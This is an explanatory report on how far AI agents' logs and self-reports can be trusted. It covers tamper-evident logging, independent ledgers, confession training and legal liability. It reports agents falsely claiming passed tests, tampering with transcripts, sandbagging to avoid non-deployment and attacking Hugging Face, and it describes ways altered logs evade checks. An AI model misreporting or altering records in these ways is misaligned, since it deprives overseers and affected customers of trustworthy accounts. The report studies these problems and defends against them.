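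The engineer can get around this in two ways. He can delete entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. Or he can change entry 2 and recompute everything after it, so that entry 3 carries 51d8 and gets a new fingerprint. To catch him, the auditor needs the original last fingerprint, e95b, and the number of entries from someone the engineer doesn't control.

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens plans for editing the human genome. The paper acknowledges that the same administrator controls the software's log and the program that verifies it. The log's chain therefore exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

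### Signatures and timestamps

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the retailer signs e95b, the signature covers all three entries, because a change to any of them would change e95b. An engineer without the private key could still recompute the chain, but he couldn't sign the new last fingerprint.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested signed records of people's decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. The verifier detected all nine kinds of attack on 200 signed records. When the system required signatures from two people, all 2,000 attempts with a single key failed. The scheme doesn't protect against a stolen key or a signer who lies. A signature still ties a lie to a particular key, which helps if the key belongs to an employee the retailer can dismiss,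 but a key that belongs to the harness identifies only a program.

To timestamp a log, an outside service receives the log's fingerprint, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the log itself. If the retailer obtained a timestamp for e95b at 14:05 on the day of the update, it can show that this version of the log existed a week before the customers complained. The timestamp doesn't show that the deployment happened at 14:02. It also doesn't stop a retailer from timestamping two versions that afternoon and later producing whichever suits it.

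*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) combines a signature over a whole run with an outside timestamp and an entry in an append-only register. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests, but someone who holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would reveal it. NovaFabric captured every expected model call and tool call, but on average only about 65% of the evidence that each test scenario was meant to produce.

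Even this much protection is unusual. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tools for tracing agent runs, and none offered cryptographic protection against changes to stored logs.

### Edits made after the run

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection adds. They simulated a log of 10,000 entries and made each kind of change at ten positions, including the last two entries.

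| Change | Hash chain alone | With a stored fingerprint for each batch of 100 entries | With batch fingerprints posted publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry carried its fingerprint. The last row covers a dishonest operator who keeps two logs, each with a valid chain, and shows them to different people. Posting the fingerprints on a public blockchain exposed this, because anyone could compare a log with the version the operator had committed to. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting them costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on one of the cheaper networks.

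The simulated attackers must not have recomputed the later fingerprints, since a chain by itself can't catch someone who does. The 90% therefore applies to careless or poorly informed tampering. Public posting also protects against better-informed attackers, but only for batches already posted. If an agent produces one entry a second, an intruder could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries.

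### Entries that were false when the harness wrote them

Dai and colleagues tested their hash chain by making aider, a coding harness, write false logs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

This result is compatible with the near-perfect detection of later edits. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed entries after the program had computed their fingerprints, so the fingerprints no longer matched. Dai and colleagues made the entries false before that step. If the harness falsely writes "142 tests passed" at 14:01, it computes the fingerprint 51d8 from that text, so entry 3 matches its fingerprint from the beginning. The retailer could sign that log and get a genuine timestamp for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and don't claim that every action reaches their recorder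 or that a compromised machine writes true entries.

In the payments dispute, a valid chain with an outside timestamp would be strong evidence that the retailer did not change its log after the complaints. It would not show whether the harness had recorded the run correctly.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three keep a log to which the harness only adds entries, and one of these includes a checksum that the harness computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log. The audit covers only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code. Human annotators did not check these findings. In the parts of the audit they did check, they agreed with the language model on 26 of 33 verdicts, slightly below the 80% standard that Dai and colleagues had set.

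SWE-agent drops replies that contain several tool calls, and in runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of its 28 logs lacked calls that the model had made. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a log whether it was sound. Some models send several calls at once more often than others, so an operator that changes its model may also change how complete its logs are.

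### Readers looking for altered logs

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice that something in a log was wrong. They took 115 logs of short programming tasks and made one change in a copy of each, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. Three language models and a panel of 20 people then judged one copy at a time, without the original beside it. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the published rates.

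| Reader | Altered copies judged altered | Originals judged altered | Likelihood ratio of "altered" | Likelihood ratio of "not altered" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 3.8 | 1.4 |

Claude's verdict that a log has been altered is fairly strong evidence. But an investigator more often wants reassurance that a log is sound, and a verdict to that effect is weak evidence, whether it comes from Claude or the human panel. If she thought there was a 50% chance that someone had altered the payments log, she should still put the chance at about 35% if Claude judged it sound, or about 41% if the human panel did.

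These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would be easier to find. Dai and colleagues repaired their script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, close to chance. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional investigators might do better.

The wording of the question also mattered. Dai and colleagues asked Claude whether each of the 14 aider logs with an added false sentence was a faithful account, and it objected to all 14. The sentence claimed a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the log. When they had asked only what happened during the agent's run, Claude had quoted the sentence every time as the agent's own report. Asking directly didn't help with omissions. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

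Logs are still very useful for finding out what went wrong. With the log, the output of the failing test and the final code changes, the three models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%. But the models overstated how many of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude's figure was 87% when the true figure was 69%, Gemini's was 96% when it was 41%, and DeepSeek's was 94% when it was 48%.

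In one log, a tool output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent's next message said that all checks had passed. A reader could easily mistake that message for a test result, but it only records the agent's claim that the checks passed.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

No one can prove from an agent's own log that the log is complete, so Dai and colleagues built a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness. A harness can't run an agent without sending messages to the model and acting on the computer. The ledger therefore saves every request to the model and every reply, and notes each program that starts and each file that changes. The harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by a route the ledger doesn't record.

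Ordinary software then compares the two records in both directions:

- It looks for each item from the ledger in the log. If the model replied that one payments test had failed and the log has no such reply, the harness has left it out.
- It looks for each item from the log in the ledger. If the log has the model reporting 142 passes and the ledger has no such message, the harness has invented or rewritten it.

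An auditor checks a list of unpaid invoices in both directions for the same reason.

Some differences are legitimate because the harness itself writes some text, such as error notices. The software therefore needs a list of exemptions, and whoever writes it can make the results look better than they are. In an earlier test with DeepSeek, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. When Dai and colleagues added exemptions after reading those logs, false alarms fell to 1.

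They therefore fixed all the rules and exemptions before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. In this test, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations.

| Alteration | Found |
|---|---|
| Item added | 19 of 19 |
| Item rewritten | 16 of 17 |
| Item removed | 29 of 30 |

The software raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. When the researchers compared logs with the ledger from a different run, the software flagged every log, so the rules were not too loose to flag anything.

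The comparison raised no false alarms in 84 unaltered logs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. That limit assumes the runs were independent, and many of them repeated the same tasks. Still, only 2 of the 66 altered logs passed, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 33 in favour of the log being unaltered. An investigator who put the chance of such an alteration at 50% would lower it to about 3% after a pass. A much simpler program did better than any of the readers because it could compare the log with something else.

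### Attempts to defeat the comparison

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false items that the software would miss. The software caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A harness could therefore copy a real "all tests passed" from noon and place it after a failed test at 14:00. A stricter rule, which matches each ledger item only once, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

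In a harder test, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The false result appeared in both the log and the ledger's copy of the messages. But the ledger had also saved the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

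### What a second record leaves open

The ledger can confirm that the model wrote "all tests passed", but not that the tests passed. If the model makes a false claim and the harness copies it correctly, the two records agree. False claims like this are the most common problem in the studies of agents' reports, and finding them still requires someone to compare the claim with the test results. On the main set of runs, giving model readers the ledger changed the share of runs in which they named the fault by two points or less.

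The comparison also cannot fully check the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so the ledger has only its exit code. In the payments update, the last output might well be the deployment script's, which includes the time of 14:02.

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest, which is what the customers doubt. A retailer that runs the ledger could rewrite it to match a false log. The model provider's copies offer a partial check, since the retailer can't change them. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger exactly. But those copies cover only messages to and from the model, not what happened on the retailer's servers, and they help only if the provider keeps them and is willing to release them.

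The tests used fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, on five harnesses with a single operator. An agent that works for days, hands tasks to other agents or uses machines the ledger does not cover would be harder to record. Storage could also matter, since the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mainly because it saved repeated copies of files that two harnesses kept rewriting.

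### The records in the Hugging Face investigation

A recent investigation shows what evidence investigators have when a run is longer and nobody has planned for a dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

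The investigators relied mainly on two sets of records that OpenAI supplied. One contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and the other contained about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added transcripts after the investigators reported that the set was incomplete, but a small share of the relevant activity was still missing. The investigators had to reconstruct the times in their graphs, and they couldn't explain why many agents' runs had stopped at the same point early on July 12.

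The investigators found that agents had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, making parts of them false. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed entries that were already false when the system recorded them.

The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), their report says they noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

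The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which Wijk called "very credulous." The models in the log-reading tests made a similar mistake when they counted an agent's words as independent support.

Wijk and colleagues could still establish a lot, because a transcript can be incomplete or wrong in places and still be informative about the rest. But they couldn't tell from their two main sources how much was missing from both, and checking OpenAI's account of the incident was outside the investigation's scope. A separate ledger might have let them find some of the false entries without asking a model which account to believe. An operator has to start the ledger before the run, because nobody can recreate it from the log afterwards.

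## Experiments in training models to report honestly

Developers have tried training models to report honestly because even a ledger outside the harness can't make an agent's claims true. This training doesn't depend on fear of punishment, but it helps only if honest reports actually score higher than false ones.

### OpenAI's confessions method

If a model gets a single score for its work and its account of the work, admitting a fault may lower that score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate the two:

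1. The model answers a request, and the developer scores the answer as usual.
2. A system message, which comes from the software and not the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. A second model scores the confession for honesty alone. It looks for a complete list, an accurate assessment and coverage of the uncertainties.
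5. Training makes high-scoring confessions more likely. A confession's score never changes the score for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model got the counts wrong but labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" anyway, which could fool a scorer that was bad at counting. The model then acknowledged in its confession that it had not met the requirement. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line that rewards offenders for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from the offence.

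Courts credit statements against interest because they harm the speaker. This method deliberately removes that harm, so a confession is no more credible for being damaging. Its weight as evidence depends on how often such confessions are wrong.

### Missed faults and false confessions

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all runs, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in half of all runs, it failed to confess in about 9% of those, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it failed to confess in 44%.

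*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 tests. It also gives a breakdown for five tests of hallucination (stating invented facts).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so any calculation from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed falsely after about 21% of its sound answers. A confession therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in favour of a hallucination. When the model doesn't confess, the ratio is about 11 in favour of a sound answer, or about 5 if the missing 4.7% were all unconfessed hallucinations. Both are well above 1.9, the highest ratio a claim of complete review could reach in OverclaimBench.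 But inventing a fact is a different fault from claiming work that never happened, so the rates may not carry over.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data to train the model. It also points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

Barak and colleagues followed up on their earlier work by comparing a newer version of the model before and after confession training. Training made the model's confessions more likely to identify misbehaviour as a broken instruction rather than express uncertainty about it. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model rarely reported misbehaviour in those cases even before training.

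One test seemed to show the opposite. The model learned that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that mark. After training, it confessed to this in full less often. Barak and colleagues found that most of the confessions admitted the wrong answers but not the reason for them. Such a confession might still be enough for an engineer, who would know to check the work.

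### Training on small admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a simpler method on GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two training examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer, for a total of 770. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

They then gave the model a hidden objective along with its ordinary task and told it to keep the objective secret. In one case, it had to book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. Before training, the model never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly. After training, its answers identified the runs with hidden objectives almost perfectly. In runs without a hidden objective, it falsely admitted to having one no more than 1% of the time.

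This is an impressive result from so little training, but the model was admitting what someone had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded. It completed the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. In the payments dispute, everyone already knows what the retailer told the agent to do but disagrees about what happened. The training also taught the model to give some false answers so it would have something to admit. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by putting the honesty training in an add-on that stays switched off during ordinary work.

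### Claims of completed work

For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty and counted misleading final reports, such as false claims to have completed or verified something. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer Astra. In another test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

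The card describes changes throughout Astra's training, including penalties for cheating, but doesn't show which ones made its reports more honest. So the improvement can't be attributed to confessions or any other single method.

In its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI estimated that Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The estimate came from simulations whose rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, more than the estimated improvement. Some of that error may cancel out because OpenAI simulated both models. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol took actions that users would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. The card also describes a case in which Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this, Sol found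 that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

### How ordinary training can reward a bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how training can make reports less honest. They asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function failed, which a program then checked. It could also answer "correct", which earned a reward without any check.

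Suppose each answer pays one point. Before this training, one model's examples of failure worked 73.5% of the time, so reporting a bug in a faulty program earned 0.735 points on average, while calling the program correct always earned 1. Bottman and Oblomkov's basic rule is that honesty survives if

p × r > b

where p is the success rate of the model's bug reports, r is the reward for a successful one, and b is the reward for the unchecked answer. No run that satisfied this rule ended with honesty collapsed. When the reward for bug reports was low enough, both coding models ended up recognising at most 20% of the buggy programs.

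Increasing the reward for bug reports helps only up to a point. When p × r was three times b, the two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy, so a developer who rewards admissions too generously can expect false ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately created the flaw in the reward by withholding tests that would have exposed the false answers, but a developer whose tests miss a bug creates the same flaw by accident. In a logic version of the task, the researchers could still read the right answer from a model's internal activity after its reports had become dishonest, so training had changed what the model reported without erasing its information about the right answer.

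Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of the model saved during a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and another on invented documents claiming that the grader rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

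| Saved version | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the later stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These rates suggest that continued training for capabilities can undermine honest reporting, though they come from saved versions of o3 that had no safety training, not the o3 that customers used.

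### Faults the model doesn't recognise

According to OpenAI, almost all the faults missing from confessions were ones the model hadn't noticed or that came from ambiguous instructions. This suggests that the model rarely hid faults deliberately, but someone relying on the work still wouldn't learn about the missing ones. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." But for some tables the code stopped before it added the indexes. If the agent hadn't noticed this fault, training it to be honest would not have led it to confess it.

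The list of instructions in a confession might still help. If the list named new, rebuilt and recovered tables separately, an engineer would know what to test. Barak and colleagues concede that a model might answer honestly about everything on the list without revealing a problem nobody had thought to ask about.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models predict their own behaviour poorly. When researchers described a situation and asked models how they would act, the answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did, and the answers understated harmful behaviour. An engineer who asks an agent how often it misreports test results will therefore learn very little from the answer. Confessing after a run is an easier task because the model has the run in its context.

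### Confessions that only sound honest

The model that scores confessions can be wrong about what happened, so it might reward a confession that merely sounds candid. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that a score based only on behaviour can't directly reward a model for reporting what it believes. It can reward true statements, and then a model does best by reporting what it believes is most likely true. In the paper's example, an infallible video review after the match checks every decision by a football referee. OpenAI's scorer, by contrast, can make mistakes, and the method doesn't use known correct answers.

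Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is usually the easier way to score well. Suppose a false denial would fool the scorer half the time. A model that cheated can show exactly how it cheated, and if the scorer accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns a higher score on average. The researchers tested this by using a weak model to score both answers and confessions in the word-count task. Over time, the model being trained got better at fooling the scorer with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

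The word-count task suits this argument because anyone can count the words once a confession identifies the sentence. With a subtle fault in the payments code, a false claim of compliance can be as hard to expose as the fault itself. If the scorer accepted such false claims more often than honest confessions, training would favour the false claims.

Models also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits it hadn't been trained to have. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a model with no planted fault that gave a detailed and alarming confession, taking the specifics largely from the question. In the same experiments, confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the prompt.

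### Tests and real use

A model that has learned what graders reward might confess only when it expects to be graded. Barak and colleagues propose adding confessions to all of a model's ordinary training tasks, so that it doesn't learn to confess only in tasks that look like safety tests. Even then, the model might not confess when working in a retailer's systems, which may look unlike any training task.

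To get closer to real use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Sol and Astra. Its monitor flagged Astra for less serious misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks and Sol in 19.46%, and deception was among the categories that fell. But in 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

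That supports a real improvement, but a model can suspect a test without saying so in writing. Apollo Research also tested Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, as Transformer reports. Developers also acknowledge that reading a model's written reasoning is a limited check on its behaviour. The retailer can partly avoid the problem by comparing a random sample of confessions from real updates with the test server's records.

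### Error rates a court or auditor could use

To judge how much to trust a particular report, a court or auditor would need an error rate for that exact model version and kind of task, measured by someone other than the developer. A description of the training doesn't show how reliable the report is.

Even closely related models can differ. Smyth and colleagues found that when reviews had missed at least one file, GPT-5.6-sol falsely claimed full coverage in 58% of them and GPT-5.6-terra in 34%. Terra more often left the gap out of its report, so which model looks more honest also depends on whether the tester counts omissions as well as false claims. The task matters too, since OpenAI's results for Sol in chat and coding were mixed. A developer may also report only a ratio, such as "four times as often", which could mean 40% and 10% or 4% and 1%.

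An independent tester could run the payments agent on 300 updates with planted faults and 300 without, using the retailer's harness and instructions, and ask it for a confession after each update. Suppose the agent reported no fault after 6 of the faulty updates and 270 of the sound ones. A report of no fault would then have a likelihood ratio of 90% ÷ 2%, or 45, and would raise a 50% belief that an update was sound to about 98%. Even if the agent reported all 300 faults, its true miss rate could still be about 1%.

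Some of the planted faults should pass the tests, as the missing indexes do. Otherwise the tester would measure how well the agent reports failures that the test runner has already printed.

Such a measurement would answer one of the questions in the draft note to Rule 707, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. An auditor could use it to decide how many updates to check by hand. It would stop applying if the developer replaced the model, and perhaps if the retailer changed the harness or reworded the request for a confession. The retailer therefore needs to record the exact versions of the model, harness and request with every run, and the developer needs to keep old model versions available long enough for testing after a dispute begins.

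## Developer liability, insurance and bonds in place of personal sanction

An agent's error rate goes out of date whenever somebody changes the model, the harness or the prompt, so the retailer and the developer need a reason to keep measuring it. The law could give them one by making them pay when the agent's reports are false.

### Employers and their employees' records

Under vicarious liability, employers have long had to pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employer was not at fault. If a lift mechanic signs an inspection sheet without looking at the brakes and the lift falls, the injured passenger can sue the mechanic's employer, which is far more likely to be able to pay. The employer therefore has a reason to re-inspect some lifts and dismiss mechanics who invent inspections. Its liability makes the sheets more credible because mechanics fear dismissal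 and re-inspection catches some false sheets.

The threat of dismissal doesn't deter an AI agent, but its operator can check its reports or replace the model. Holding the operator vicariously liable is difficult because the doctrine requires a wrong by an employee, and the law doesn't regard software as a person who can commit one. A court could treat the agent's words as the operator's own, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. Otherwise the claimant has to show that the operator or developer was careless or supplied a defective product.

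### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the customers in the payments dispute would have to show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. A false log seldom causes a loss by itself. Here the faulty update took the customers' money, and the retailer owes them refunds whatever the log contains. The agent's final report matters if the engineer read "all tests passed" and so left the service running all afternoon. The customers could argue that a careful company would have checked the test output, especially now that researchers have published how often agents misreport their work.

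The developer is harder to hold liable. It would probably argue that it told users to check the agent's work and that its contract with the retailer limits what it owes. US courts also restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, manufacturers can be liable even if they weren't careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes them liable for damage from defective products, including software, put on the market from December 9, 2026. The UK's Law Commission proposed treating software and AI similarly in October, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

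The explanatory recitals of the European Union's Product Liability Directive treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer but don't treat information as a product. An agent's false report is probably information, so a claimant would have to argue that the agent or its harness was defective.

The payments customers couldn't claim under the directive because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Companies can't claim under it either, so the retailer couldn't use it against the developer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

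The directive fits physical damage better. Suppose a manufacturer sells a heater in 2027 and later has an agent update its software. The agent reports that the overheating test passed, though it never ran the test, and the heater burns a customer's floor. Her claim would proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as photographs of the damage and the date of the update.
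2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, which could include the agent's log. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the heater was defective.
4. If it does comply but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

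The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to her.

A manufacturer that never kept a log has none to disclose. According to the recitals, courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required means of logging its operation. But this presumption concerns the heater's record of its own operation, not the log of the agent that rewrote its software.

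### Progress towards national laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must adopt by December 9. In June only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. In November Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, reported no significant progress.

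Germany had also finished by then, having published its act on October 27. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers. The customer with the burnt floor could therefore ask for the model provider's copies of the agent's messages, which the heater manufacturer would find hard to alter. If the provider refused, the court could penalise it but wouldn't presume that the heater was defective.

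Sweden will miss the deadline. A parliamentary committee backed its bill on November 19 and the vote was planned for November 25, but the proposed law would not start until January 1, 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). When a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

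### Defendants who can't pay

Liability also deters less when the defendant can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a start-up has $1 million, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of damage through a false test report. Checking every report against an independent record would cost $50,000 a year and remove the risk. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so the checks are worth their cost. But the start-up can lose only $1 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it saves money by not checking. Increasing the damages to $100 million wouldn't change its decision.

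The start-up also wouldn't choose to pay about $200,000 a year for full insurance to protect $1 million. Compulsory insurance could solve the problem if the insurer could see whether the start-up checked its agent's reports. The start-up would then check, because the insurer would charge $200,000 without the checks and almost nothing with them. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the start-up checked, it would charge the same price either way, and the insured start-up would have even less reason to check.

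Even the largest developers might be unable to pay for the worst accidents. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers specialising in AI put these companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. One of these insurers said coverage on the scale the developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

### How a surety bond would work

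A surety bond is a guarantee, arranged before anything goes wrong, that money will be available to pay claims. The retailer would pay an annual fee to a bonding company, called the surety. If the retailer broke the promise that the bond covered, its customers could claim on the bond. The surety would pay valid claims up to the bond's limit and then demand the money back from the retailer, whereas an insurer normally bears the loss itself.

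To deter a deliberate falsehood, the bond must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. Suppose the retailer saves $30,000 by releasing an update based on a false "all tests passed" report, and the chance of detection is 5%. The bond must exceed $30,000 ÷ 0.05, or $600,000. If an independent test server raised the chance of detection to 50%, a bond of just over $60,000 would be enough.

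A bond large enough to deter one falsehood may not deter twenty. Twenty such releases would gain the retailer $600,000, with about a 64% chance that someone would detect at least one. If the retailer could lose the $600,000 bond only once, its expected loss would be about $385,000, which is less than its gain. To deter all twenty, the bond would have to exceed about $935,000, or the retailer would have to forfeit $600,000 for each proven falsehood.

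These figures apply only if someone at the retailer knows the report is false. If nobody does, the bond can't deter a lie, but it still gives the retailer a reason to check the report.

The surety's right to repayment puts pressure on the retailer only while it has money. If the retailer went bankrupt, the surety would still pay the customers but would bear the loss itself, so sureties often ask weaker companies for collateral. The bond should also tie payment to an event that outsiders can verify, such as the agent reporting that tests passed when the test server recorded a failure. A bond that promised only that "the agent reports honestly" would lead to a dispute over every claim.

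### Insurance for agents

Insurers already cover some AI agents' mistakes, but not always under ordinary policies. A commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and ended up with a special policy, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026).

Many businesses rely on "silent" cover, policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks fall into this category, Hindustan Times reports. But insurers are starting to add exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these, CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Berkley, an insurer, goes further by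 excluding claims from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to offer smaller US businesses a policy covering losses from agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or produce inaccurate output. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists misdirected transactions among the losses this policy may cover, so a policy like it might help the payments retailer.

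In April 2026 a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, so they may not pay when a company's own agent uses valid credentials. A policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Retailers that use the same model could likewise all suffer from the same kind of false report.

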